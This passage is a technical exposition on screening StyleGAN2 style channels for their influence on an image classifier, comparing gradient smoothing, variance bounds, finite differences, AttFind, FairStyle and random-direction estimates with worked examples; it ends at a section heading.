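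Smilkov and colleagues judged all of this by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's heatmaps were more coherent than the plain gradient's, meaning that the bright areas fell on the object rather than the background. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because if the classifier uses the background, a heatmap that leaves the background dark is wrong even though it looks better. They acknowledge that they had no ground truth to compare with, and that the sharpening could have some other cause, such as noise affecting different textures differently.

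### Adding the noise to the channels

To screen channels, the user adds the noise to the style vector instead of the image:

$$\text{SG}_c(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F_t(G(s+\varepsilon_n))}{\partial s_c}$$

For each copy, the user draws a random number for each channel, adds these numbers to $s$ and computes the gradient as before, keeping the generator's own random noise fixed. Averaging the $N$ gradients channel by channel gives the scores. Fifty copies take 50 backward passes, however many channels there are.

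Noise added to the styles passes through the generator and changes the hair, the light or the shape of the jaw. The slopes therefore describe how the classifier responds to pictures the generator can produce. Adding noise to the pixels would instead make the photograph grainy, and the classifier may respond to grain in ways that have nothing to do with faces.

However, the noise moves all 9,088 channels at once. If each channel moves by about $\sigma$, the style vector moves by about $\sigma\sqrt{9{,}088} \approx 95\sigma$. A noise level that looks harmless for one channel can therefore make the noisy copies show a different person.

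### The gradient of a blurred logit

Suppose we replace the logit at every point by the average logit over the noisy copies around it:

$$\bar F_\sigma(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[F_t(G(s+\varepsilon))\right]$$

This blurs the function as a soft lens blurs a picture. Details much smaller than $\sigma$ disappear and broad trends remain. The noise doesn't depend on $s$, so differentiating the average gives the same result as averaging the derivatives:

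$$\frac{\partial \bar F_\sigma(s)}{\partial s_c} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F_t(G(s+\varepsilon))}{\partial s_c}\right]$$

SmoothGrad approaches the right-hand side as $N$ grows, so it estimates the gradient of the blurred logit rather than the original logit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives mild conditions for swapping the gradient and the average: the function must be locally integrable and its gradient must grow no faster than a polynomial. The swap still holds for a ReLU network, despite its creases, because a noisy copy lands exactly on a crease with probability zero. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses this to extend a result about smooth networks to ReLU networks. A user without access to gradients can estimate the gradient of the blurred logit from logits alone.

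The noise level $\sigma$ determines which function the scores describe, while the number of copies $N$ determines only how precisely they describe it. For this reason, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) uses separate symbols for the expected score and the sample average. Increasing $N$ from 50 to 5,000 brings a ranking closer to the one given by the blurred gradient at the chosen $\sigma$, but it does not correct a poorly chosen $\sigma$.

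Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, work this out in general. They allow any blurring kernel $\varphi$, which says how much weight a copy at displacement $t$ should get, and any distribution $p$ for drawing the copies. With $g$ for the gradient, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{g(s - t_i)\,\varphi(t_i)}{p(t_i)}$$

They prove that it is unbiased and converges to the blurred gradient. The sampling distribution affects only the speed of convergence, since the kernel determines the limit. In SmoothGrad the kernel and the sampling distribution are the same Gaussian, so every copy has a weight of 1. With 9,088 channels, reweighting the gradients from one $\sigma$ to get the scores for another, instead of computing new ones, fails unless the two levels are almost equal. Each weight is a product of 9,088 factors, so a handful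 of copies would dominate the sum.

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) treats a smoothed explanation as a description of a surrogate function, and measures how far the surrogate's sharp changes differ from those of the original network. Any gap is a drawback for someone who wants the classifier's exact behaviour at one point. It matters less for screening, where the target is the effect of a visible edit, which also covers some distance. SmoothGrad still matches such an edit only loosely, because the edit moves one channel in one direction, while SmoothGrad averages over both directions and over simultaneous changes in every other channel.

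### The three channels again

The formula $y = 0.8\,s_1 + 4\tanh(s_2) + 0.3\sin(20\,s_3)$ shows how much SmoothGrad's ranking depends on $\sigma$. At $s = (0, 3, 0)$, the plain gradient ranks $s_3$ first, even though changing $s_3$ can shift $y$ by at most 0.3. It ranks $s_2$ last because the tanh curve is nearly flat at 3, although lowering $s_2$ to −3 would reduce $y$ by almost 8.

For $s_1$, the blurred slope is always 0.8. For $s_3$, it is $6e^{-200\sigma^2}$. For $s_2$, it is the slope of the tanh curve, averaged over a normal distribution centred on 3.

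| Noise level | Expected score of $s_1$ | Expected score of $s_2$ | Expected score of $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 0.8 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.19 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.57 | almost 0 |

At a noise level of 0.1, the false leader is still narrowly ahead. At a noise level of 1, it no longer leads, because each copy lands on a different part of the ripple and the slopes average out. The score of $s_2$ has risen about fivefold but is still less than a quarter of the score of $s_1$, because only copies with $s_2$ well below 3 reach the steep part of the curve, and only 2.3% of copies have $s_2$ below 1.

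Those are expected scores, but a real run averages only $N$ copies. For $s_3$, the slope varies from copy to copy with a standard deviation of about 4.2, so with 10 copies the average has a standard error of about 1.3, which is larger than the score of $s_1$. $s_3$ would come first by chance in slightly more than half of such runs. With 50 copies, the standard error is 0.6 and $s_3$ would still come first in about 18% of runs. Ranking $s_3$ below $s_2$ in 19 runs out of 20 would take about 1,800 copies.

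The 50 copies that Smilkov and colleagues judged sufficient by eye may not be enough for a ranking. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) reports from earlier work that the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many. Having many channels also makes it more likely that some will score high by chance. If 9,000 channels all had a blurred slope of zero and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would typically be about four standard errors from zero. A high score that is only two or three times its standard error is therefore suspect, and computing the standard error takes no further gradients.

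Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) propose a faster alternative to SmoothGrad, called SmoothDiff, in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*. A gradient is a product of the derivatives of a network's successive layers, and SmoothGrad averages the whole product over many noisy copies. SmoothDiff splits this average up across the network and smooths only the nonlinear steps that make the gradients jump. They report a speedup of more than two orders of magnitude. The average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages, so I would check SmoothDiff's ranking against a long SmoothGrad run before trusting it. StyleGAN2 needs extra care because its styles multiply the weights and most layers then rescale the result, so the logit depends nonlinearly on the styles even apart from the activation functions.

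Smoothing does not remove the variation between training runs. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that a classifier's pixel gradients vary considerably with its random initialization, and that SmoothGrad's heatmaps can differ qualitatively too. This does not matter when the aim is to test one particular classifier, including its quirks, but it is a reason not to attribute a single network's ranking to the training data.

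### One noise level does not fit every channel

A single $\sigma$ suits pixels because they all share one range, but style channels have different ranges. Let $d_c$ be the standard deviation of channel $c$ over many generated faces, and suppose $d_c$ is 0.1 for one channel and 5 for another. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ moves the first channel by five standard deviations, to values that rarely or never occurred in the generator's training. It moves the second by a tenth of a standard deviation, which may be too little to smooth out any of the small ripples in the classifier's output along that channel.

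SmoothGrad adds noise to all the channels before computing each gradient, so if the noise in a few narrow channels ruins the picture, the gradients for the other channels also measure how the classifier responds to a ruined picture.

The simplest fix is to make each channel's noise proportional to its spread, $\sigma_c = k\,d_c$, and to scale the averaged slopes by $d_c$, as with a plain gradient. This is the same as measuring each channel in units of its own standard deviation and using a single noise level $k$ for all of them.

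The remaining choice is $k$. After the usual preprocessing, pixel values in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, run from about −2.12 to 2.64 and have a standard deviation near 1. Smilkov and colleagues' noise level of 10 to 20% of the range therefore corresponds to a $k$ of roughly 0.5 to 1. I would start well below that for channels, because people can easily recognize what is in a grainy photograph, but independent changes to 9,088 styles can alter everything about a face. It helps to look at a few of the noisy copies, since the scores apply to a different face if the copies no longer resemble the original.

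Even with pixels, using one noise level for all of them can push values near the ends of the range outside it. Zhou and other colleagues studied this problem in *AdaptGrad* (2025). In an earlier version, *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (2024), they applied SmoothGrad to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 50 copies each and noise at 20% of the range. Every photograph produced pixel values darker than black or brighter than white, and these made up 12.62% of the total. Adding copies doesn't lower this share, because the new ones go out of range just as often.

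AdaptGrad gives each pixel its own noise level:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{\min(|x_i - x_{\min}|,\ |x_i - x_{\max}|)}{2.24}$$

The numerator is the distance to the nearer end of the range, and the constant 2.24 follows from the recommended setting, which keeps at least 95% of samples within the range. A mid-grey pixel therefore gets a lot of noise, while a black pixel gets none.

Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap concentrates on a few pixels. On the classifier VGG16, the plain gradient scored 0.542, SmoothGrad 0.533 and AdaptGrad 0.561, and the order was the same on two other classifiers. The differences are small, and a heatmap may concentrate on the wrong pixels. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that using only the nearer end of the range can leave more of the original gradient noise.

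I doubt that AdaptGrad's rule should carry over to channels unchanged. A style has no hard limits, though a user could set some, such as the extremes seen in generated faces. But faces with eyeglasses tend to have unusual values in the eyeglasses channels, which is how Wu and colleagues found those channels. With such limits, the rule would add almost no noise to those channels and leave their scores close to the plain gradient on the faces where smoothing might be most useful. Noise proportional to each channel's spread avoids this.

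Keeping each channel in its normal range doesn't guarantee a normal face either, because the channels are correlated in generated faces. A user could draw the noise in *w* and let each layer compute its styles as usual. Each layer's styles are a fixed linear function of *w* plus a constant, so Gaussian noise in *w* becomes Gaussian noise in $s$ with the natural correlations. The average is still the gradient of a blurred logit, but the blur is different. *SmoothHess*, by Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, is a precedent for choosing the blur's shape. It uses a Gaussian with a chosen covariance to estimate how pairs of inputs interact.

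### When slopes cancel

Averaging removed $s_3$ from the top of the list because its positive and negative slopes cancelled. The same cancellation can hide a channel that matters. Suppose a classifier is most confident about spectacle frames of one thickness, and the channel $s_4$ controls the thickness, so that the logit is $6 - 3s_4^2$. The plain gradient, $-6s_4$, is zero at $s_4 = 0$. The expected SmoothGrad score there is also zero for every $\sigma$, because the slopes for copies with thicker frames cancel those for copies with thinner ones. Yet moving the channel by 1 in either direction halves the logit.

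Squaring each slope before averaging prevents this:

$$\nu_c = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial F_t(G(s+\varepsilon))}{\partial s_c}\right)^2\right]$$

For the frames channel, $\nu$ is $36\sigma^2$, which is far from zero at any noticeable noise level. This is the same mean squared slope as before, but taken over noisy copies of one face instead of over different faces. Averaging absolute values would also prevent cancellation, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model. At least one widely used SmoothGrad implementation squares the gradients by default, so it is worth checking what the software computes.

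The mean squared slope splits into two parts:

$$\nu_c = m_c^2 + \text{Var}\left(\frac{\partial F_t(G(s+\varepsilon))}{\partial s_c}\right)$$

where $m_c$ is the expected SmoothGrad score. The variance term is a method in its own right, called VarGrad, and it is high for channels whose slope is unstable. All three numbers come from the same $N$ gradients.

Averaging squared slopes can still rank the channels wrongly. At $\sigma = 1$ the square roots of the mean squared slopes in the three-channel example are 0.8 for $s_1$, 0.50 for $s_2$ and 4.24 for $s_3$. The estimate for $s_2$ has improved again, but $s_3$ is wrongly back in first place. A rapid ripple of height 0.3 and a genuine hump both have steep sides, so their squared slopes can't be used to tell them apart.

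### What squared slopes guarantee

Kucherenko and Song survey a bound on an input's share of the variance, which gives the squared version a theoretical justification too. To apply the bound here, we treat the noisy copies as a small population of pictures whose logits have variance $V$. A channel's total share $S_c$ is the average fraction of $V$ that remains when all the other channels are fixed.

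Sobol' and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, prove that slopes limit this share. The argument is short:

1. Fix all the channels except $c$, and let $u$ be the logit minus its average over the noise in channel $c$. Then $u$ averages to zero, and the mean of $u^2$ is the variance due to $c$ at this setting of the others.
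2. For any such function of a normally distributed variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $u^2$ is at most $\sigma^2$ times the mean of $(u')^2$. A function can't vary much without being steep somewhere. Straight lines reach the limit exactly.
3. The subtracted average doesn't depend on channel $c$, so $u'$ is simply the slope of the logit along $c$.
4. Averaging both sides over all settings of the other channels and dividing by $V$ gives

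$$S_c \le \frac{\sigma^2 \nu_c}{V}$$

There is a matching limit from below. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, give one that uses the mean slope, which here is the expected SmoothGrad score. If we measure the channel from its starting value, the two limits together are

$$\frac{\sigma^2 m_c^2}{V} \;\le\; S_c \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 \nu_c}{V}$$

The gap between them is $\sigma^2/V$ times the variance that VarGrad measures. A high SmoothGrad score guarantees that a channel matters among the noisy copies, and a low mean squared slope guarantees that it doesn't. If the noise level differs between channels, $\sigma_c$ replaces $\sigma$ throughout.

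The three-channel example at $\sigma = 1$ has $V \approx 0.80$:

| Channel | Lower limit | True share of the variance | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 79.6% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| $s_2$ | 4.7% | 14.8% | 30.9% |
| $s_3$ | 0% | 5.6% | 2,239% |

The upper and lower limits are equal for the linear channel, but the upper limit is useless for the ripple because no share can exceed 100%. In this example, SmoothGrad, unlike the squared average, ranks the channels in the order of their true shares.

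How close the upper limit is to the true share depends on how curved the function is. Sobol' and Kucherenko tried it on a standard test function with 15 normally distributed inputs, and the limit was never more than 1.26 times the true share. They also built a counterexample with four uniformly distributed inputs, in which the first two have equal shares of 28.9%. One of these two enters the formula through a fifth power, and its mean squared slope is larger than those of the other three inputs combined. Kucherenko and Iooss conclude that rankings by squared slope resemble rankings by share only when the function is close to linear.

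For screening, this is the better kind of error. The user can safely discard channels with a small $\nu_c$, but will sometimes waste a test on a channel with a large one. Discarding is less safe if the user keeps a fixed number of channels, because wrongly high-ranked channels like $s_3$ then displace channels that matter.

The theorem requires independent inputs. The style channels of different faces don't meet this condition, but SmoothGrad's noise does by construction, so the theorem applies here. Noise drawn in *w* would not meet the condition, and extensions of the theorem don't cover that case either. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) covers many distributions besides the uniform and the normal. *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (2026) allows inputs to depend on one another within a group,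 but the groups must still be independent.

Even where it holds, the guarantee covers only the variation among noisy copies. A channel that makes glasses appear when it is moved several standard deviations may account for almost none of the variance at a small $\sigma$. The limits are also exact only for the true averages, and a run with few copies can miss the rare steep slopes that make $\nu_c$ large. With 10 copies, there is about a 79% chance that $s_2$ never falls below 1.

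### Remove-and-retrain

Most experiments on whether smoothing improves real rankings concern pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced an influential test, remove-and-retrain, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They ranked the pixels of every image in a dataset, replaced the highest-ranked ones with the average colour and trained a new classifier from scratch on the altered images. If the replaced pixels carried the information needed to classify the images, the new classifier should do badly.

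The retraining is needed because a classifier that has never seen pictures with missing pixels fails on any such picture. Replacing 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures at random reduced accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% with it.

The table gives accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels replaced, for photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and dishes (Food-101). Lower accuracy is better. The three smoothed methods used 15 noisy copies.

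| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels replaced | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Plain gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

SmoothGrad did worse than the plain gradient and much worse than chance. Replacing the 90% of pixels that it ranked highest lowered the bird classifier's accuracy by less than two percentage points. Squaring the gradients before averaging them moved SmoothGrad from the worst method to one of the best.

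Part of the explanation is that Hooker and colleagues sorted the plain gradient and SmoothGrad by signed value, so the pixels with the most negative slopes ranked last and stayed in the picture. Channel screening avoids this problem because it sorts by absolute value. Squaring the plain gradient, which gives the same ranking as taking its absolute value, improved its result to slightly better than chance, still far short of squared SmoothGrad. Their table has no entry for SmoothGrad sorted by absolute value, which is the comparison that matters most for channels.

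Hooker and colleagues also found that for many images the mean gradient was much smaller than the mean squared gradient would suggest. For those images, Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad measure nearly the same thing, and the signed average is the small amount left after positive and negative gradients mostly cancel. With only 15 copies, some of that amount is sampling error.

However, the benchmark has a flaw that favours the winners. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished heatmaps before running the test. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though it uses only the heatmap and so can't add information about the classifier. Rankings that remove pixels in solid patches score better because a classifier can fill in scattered holes from the neighbouring pixels. On another set of bird photographs, accuracy was 61.95% after replacing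 a random 90% of the pixels but 5.33% after replacing one random rectangle of the same area, although neither choice of pixels used any information about the classifier.

Hooker and colleagues noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more widely spread pixels. The shape of the removed area could therefore explain some of the large gap in the table. Song and colleagues found that the roughness of a method's heatmaps alone accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

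I would give these results little weight when choosing a score for StyleSpace. Channels have no neighbours in the way that pixels do, so a ranking can't gain by choosing them in patches, and squared averaging may lose much of its advantage. Remove-and-retrain also measures how much information altered pictures leave for a new classifier to learn from, whereas screening is about how the existing classifier's logit changes when someone edits a face. The case for using squared slopes with channels depends more on the variance limit and on humps like the one in frame thickness, and the case against them on ripples like $s_3$. Since both scores come from the same gradients, a user can take the top channels from each list and compare them by making the edits.

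## Estimating sensitivity without gradients

Gradient saliency and SmoothGrad both need a backward pass from the logit to the channels, and some pipelines don't allow one. A company may offer its classifier only through a web service that accepts a picture and returns a score. The classifier may be a set of decision trees, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Or a step between the generator and the classifier, such as saving the picture as a JPEG file, may block the gradient. In all these cases, the user can still change a channel, generate the picture again and see how the score changes.

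If a web service returns a probability $p$ for a yes-or-no question instead of a logit, the user can recover the logit as $\ln(p/(1-p))$, but rounding hides small changes. Near 99.8%, the smallest logit change visible in a probability reported to three decimal places is about 0.4. If the service returns only a label, the user has to find how far each channel can move before the label changes, which takes several queries per channel.

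### One channel at a time

The simplest estimate moves one channel by a step $\Delta$ and divides the change in the logit by the step:

$$\alpha_c = \frac{F_t(G(s + \Delta e_c)) - F_t(G(s))}{\Delta}$$

Chen and colleagues include this finite difference in Detect as the option for classifiers without gradients. It takes one run of the generator and classifier for each of the 9,088 channels, plus one for the unchanged face.

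If the aim is to estimate the slope, the step can be too large or too small. A large step reaches places where the slope is different, which causes an error of about $|f''|\Delta/2$, where $f''$ is the curvature of the logit along the channel. A small step produces a small change in the logit, which rounding can swamp. If each recorded logit may be wrong by up to $\eta$, the difference between two of them may be wrong by $2\eta$, and dividing by $\Delta$ magnifies this. The total error is at most about

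$$\frac{|f''|\Delta}{2} + \frac{2\eta}{\Delta}$$

which is smallest when $\Delta = 2\sqrt{\eta/|f''|}$.

Rounding is a practical problem because many networks run in half precision, a 16-bit number format that saves time and memory. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring half-precision numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Suppose the logit is near 10, the slope is 0.5 and the step is 0.01. The true change in the logit is 0.005, which is smaller than that gap. Depending on where the logit started between two neighbouring numbers, the recorded change is either 0 or 0.0078. The estimated slope is then either 0 or 0.78, and thousands of channels may be tied at zero.

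In half precision, $\eta$ is about 0.004 for a logit near 10, so with a curvature of 1 the best step is about 0.125, and the slope may still be wrong by 0.125. With 32-bit numbers, both the best step and the possible error are about 0.0014. These figures include only the rounding of the final logit, but every layer adds rounding error. Nvidia's PyTorch code for StyleGAN2 can run the highest-resolution layers in half precision, and it has a setting to turn this off.

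Saving the picture as an ordinary image file also rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels. If a small step brightens a region by a tenth of a level, about one pixel in ten rises by a whole level and the others stay the same. The average brightness is roughly right, but the region now has a faint speckle that the classifier may respond to.

### Keeping the generator's noise fixed

StyleGAN2's random noise inputs can cause larger errors than rounding if they change between the two runs. If new noise shifts the logit by about 0.05, the difference between the runs has a random error of about 0.07. With a step of 0.01, this becomes an error of about 7 in the slope, which is larger than most real slopes. With a step of 3, the error is only about 0.02.

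The remedy is to draw the noise once and reuse it for every run on that face. The classifier should also be in evaluation mode, since some networks switch off units at random during training. Running the unchanged face several times shows whether the logits still vary. If they do and the user can't remove the variation, the step needs to be large enough to change the logits by clearly more than that variation.

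### What a large step measures

Fixing the rounding and the noise makes small steps accurate, but the slope may still be the wrong thing to measure. The three-channel formula, $y = 0.8\,s_1 + 4\tanh(s_2) + 0.3\sin(20\,s_3)$, is an example. The table gives its finite-difference scores at the same starting point, $s = (0, 3, 0)$.

| Step | Score of $s_1$ | Score of $s_2$ | Score of $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
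| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 5.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 2.73 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| −3 | 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.03 |

The step of 0.01 nearly reproduces the gradient and ranks the ripple $s_3$ first. The step of −3 ranks $s_2$ first, which is correct for an edit of that size, since changing $s_2$ by −3 changes $y$ by −3.98, compared with −2.4 for $s_1$ and 0.09 for $s_3$.

A finite difference is the average slope over the distance of the step:

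$$\frac{f(s + \Delta e_c) - f(s)}{\Delta} = \frac{1}{\Delta}\int_0^{\Delta} \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_c}(s + u\,e_c)\,du$$

A large finite-difference step smooths the function, as SmoothGrad does, but only along the edited channel and in a single direction. If the user would choose the same step for the final test, the score is the measured effect divided by a constant, so screening the channels already tests them.

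The direction of the step matters, however. With a step of +3, the estimated influence of $s_2$ is less than a hundredth of that of $s_1$, because the tanh curve only gets flatter in that direction. Without a gradient, the user doesn't know which direction to choose. Trying both is safer, but it amounts to the exhaustive search that screening was meant to avoid.

The two results should also be kept separate. Numerical textbooks recommend combining them in the central difference, $(f(s+\Delta e_c) - f(s-\Delta e_c))/2\Delta$, because it estimates a slope more accurately. But at the peak of its curve, the spectacle-frame channel from earlier lowers the logit equally in both directions, so the two changes cancel and the central difference is zero.

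Channels have different ranges, so the user can move each one by the same number of its own standard deviations and rank the channels by the change in the logit, without dividing by the step.

### AttFind

*Explaining in Style* introduces StylEx, which searches this way with a procedure called AttFind. AttFind looks for channels that move images towards a target class $y$, such as "no glasses", and measures each channel's effect on the logits.

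1. Collect images that the classifier does not assign to class $y$, and start an empty list of channels.
2. For each image $x$, each channel $c$ not yet on the list and each direction $d$ (up or down), move the channel, generate the image and record the change in the target's logit, $\Delta[x, c, d]$.
3. Average these changes over the images to get $\bar\Delta[c, d]$.
4. If a channel's average is positive in both directions, set both averages to zero.
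5. Add the channel and direction with the largest average to the list.
6. Remove every image on which that move raised the target's logit by more than a threshold $t$. These images count as explained.
7. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining images, until the list has $M$ channels or no images remain.

The loop in the published pseudocode continues while the list is short *or* images remain, but the accompanying description implies *and*, so anyone who copies the code should check this condition. The pseudocode also remeasures every change in each round, which is unnecessary because each edit starts from the original image. The user can fill in the table of changes once and recompute only the averages.

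The removal rule in step 6 strongly affects the result. Here are some invented changes in the logit for "no glasses" for three channels, each in its better direction, on four faces with glasses.

| Channel | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 | Face 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Q | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.75 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

With a threshold of 2, AttFind picks P first and removes faces 1 and 2. On the two remaining faces, Q averages 0.5 and R averages 3, so AttFind picks R next. This leaves no faces, so AttFind never selects Q.

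This is sensible for explaining a classifier briefly, since P and R together account for all four faces, but it is less suitable for auditing one. If P removes the glasses and Q dims the sunlight, Q is the spurious channel the audit was meant to find. The table from step 2 already has the data needed to find it, so an auditor can skip the removal rule and sort the channels by their average absolute change, or by the number of faces on which their change exceeds a threshold.

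Step 4 also drops some channels that an auditor would want. Moving the frame channel in either direction lowers the logit for "glasses" and so raises the score for "no glasses", so AttFind discards the channel as inconsistent. Because step 3 averages signed changes, a channel that pushes half of the faces towards the target and half away from it can score near zero.

For a single image, the user doesn't need the averaging or the removal rule and just takes the channels with the largest changes. Lang and Mosseri (2022), in *Introducing StylEx*, describe the class-level list as the result of repeating this search over many images. The two kinds of list can differ. van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt the system and ran AttFind on 250 faces with a classifier of perceived age. They recovered the original paper's top four attributes: skin pigmentation,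 eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. For one face, though, the top five included neck coverage and a receding hairline. They reused the original trained weights, so their result confirms the search procedure but doesn't test whether a newly trained generator would give the same list.

Changing one channel at a time can miss the effects of combinations. StylEx therefore has a second option for single images. It finds the most influential channel, keeps that change, and keeps adding the next best channel until the classifier's prediction flips. On one picture of a leaf, three changes with small individual effects together flipped the prediction between "healthy" and "sick".

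AttFind's main drawback is the number of images it has to generate. *CheXplaining in Style* (Atad, Dmytrenko et al., 2022) applied it to chest X-rays with a smaller generator. With 3,040 channels, 600 X-rays and two directions, a full table requires generating 3.6 million images. The paper's alternative, EigenFind, uses principal component analysis to find the main directions of variation and searches only eight directions, which reduces the count to 9,600. EigenFind flipped the classifier's answer on 91 to 95% of the X-rays, depending on the disease, compared with 94 to 96% for AttFind.

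Each EigenFind direction moves many channels at once, so the method doesn't rank channels. When it altered one X-ray to show an enlarged heart, a pacemaker also appeared. That is a useful discovery about the classifier, but the score of a direction that changes both the heart and the pacemaker doesn't show how much each contributes.

### FairStyle

Karakas, Dirik and colleagues (2022), in *FairStyle*, wanted to correct imbalances in what StyleGAN2 generates. Only 20% of its faces wear glasses, for example. They first needed the channel that controls each attribute, and they found it by generating 128 random faces, moving each channel down and up by 10, and averaging the absolute difference between the classifier's two scores:

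$$\text{score}_c = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{k=1}^{128}\left|C(G(s_k - 10\,e_c)) - C(G(s_k + 10\,e_c))\right|$$

The channel with the highest score wins. Over all 9,088 channels, this would take about 2.3 million images.

FairStyle takes the absolute value before averaging, so it would find the channels that AttFind's signed average misses. It also uses faces with and without the attribute, so it can detect a channel that adds glasses as well as one that removes them.

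But the formula compares the two edited faces only with each other, not with the unedited face, so the frame channel again scores zero on a face at the peak. To fix this, the user could also generate the 128 unedited faces, which takes very little extra computation, and score each channel by the larger of its two changes from the unedited face.

### Random directions

All these methods spend at least one run on each channel. An alternative is to move every channel at once by a random amount, record the logit, and work out afterwards which channels tended to be high when the logit was high. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves that this estimates the same quantity as SmoothGrad, the gradient of the blurred logit:

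$$\frac{\partial \bar F_\sigma(s)}{\partial s_c} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[F_t(G(s+\varepsilon))\,\varepsilon_c\right]$$

This holds because the blurred logit is a weighted average of the logits at all style vectors $v$, with Gaussian weights centred on $s$. Moving $s$ changes only the weights, not the logit at any given $v$. The derivative of each weight with respect to $s_c$ is the weight times $(v_c - s_c)/\sigma^2$, where $v_c - s_c$ is the noise $\varepsilon_c$. The right-hand side contains only logits, so we can estimate it without gradients.

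The difficulty is that every channel's estimate picks up noise from all the others. Suppose the logit is linear with slopes $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and the user subtracts the original face's logit from every run. A single run then estimates the slope of channel $c$ as

$$\frac{\varepsilon_c}{\sigma^2}\sum_i a_i \varepsilon_i = a_c\,\frac{\varepsilon_c^2}{\sigma^2} + \sum_{i \neq c} a_i\,\frac{\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_c}{\sigma^2}$$

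The first term averages to $a_c$ and the others average to zero, so the estimate is correct on average. But the other terms vary from run to run, and the variance of the whole estimate is $\sum_i a_i^2 + a_c^2$. If all 9,088 channels have the same slope, the standard deviation of the estimate from one run is about 95 times that slope. After 9,089 runs, the standard error is still as large as the slope, whereas moving one channel at a time would have given every slope exactly in the same number of runs.

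Random directions work much better when only a few channels matter. If ten channels have a slope of 1 and the rest have a slope of 0, 1,000 runs reduce the standard error to about 0.1, which makes the ten easy to tell from the rest.

StyleSpace is probably somewhere in between. If a classifier's slopes followed the pattern that Yan and colleagues found for the mouth region, with the top 200 channels 30 times as strong as the rest and equal slopes within each group, about 3,400 runs would place roughly 170 of those channels in the top 200. Moving one channel at a time would take about three times as many runs. However, real logits are curved, which adds more noise.

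Subtracting the original logit is important because otherwise a logit of 6 and a $\sigma$ of 0.5 would add noise of 12 to each run's estimate. Another option is mirrored sampling, which pairs each random move $\varepsilon$ with its opposite $-\varepsilon$ and uses the difference between the two logits. This removes the original logit and much of the effect of curvature, but takes two runs per direction.

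*Towards the Unification and Robustness* proves bounds on the number of samples each method needs for a given accuracy. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs for SmoothGrad, and with the number of inputs times its logarithm for the query-based version, which fits a linear model to the runs. In experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than these bounds, and SmoothGrad converged faster.

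In *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, Cai and Wunder (2023) tested random directions on pixels, with 5,000 queries per image. They deleted pixels in order of score and measured the average share of the classifier's confidence lost, so a larger loss is better. The table compares the results for handwritten digits (MNIST), which have 784 pixels, and ImageNet photographs, which have about 89,000.

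| Images | Replacement for deleted pixels | SmoothGrad | Random directions | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Black | 0.884 | 0.883 | 0.309 |
| MNIST | Random values | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.370 |
| ImageNet | Blurred copy | 0.378 | 0.381 | 0.400 |
| ImageNet | Random values | 0.856 | 0.729 | 0.743 |

On the digits, the estimates were as good as real gradients. On the photographs, they did slightly worse than deleting pixels at random. Cai and Wunder attribute this to flat stretches of the classifier's output, where slopes are misleadingly small. That could explain the third row, where SmoothGrad also does badly, but not the fourth, where it easily beats random deletion. Sampling noise more likely explains the fourth. StyleSpace, with 9,088 channels, is between the digits and the photographs in size.

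Their own method, GEEX, does better (0.795 and 0.906 on the photographs) by drawing its random moves around points on a path from a blank or blurred image to the real one. For channels, the path would run from the average face to the face under study. The result would show which channels account for the difference between the two faces' logits, which is not quite the same as the effect of an edit. On photographs, GEEX also blurs its random patterns so that neighbouring pixels change together, but this step doesn't carry over to channels because they have no neighbours.

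### Testing channels in groups

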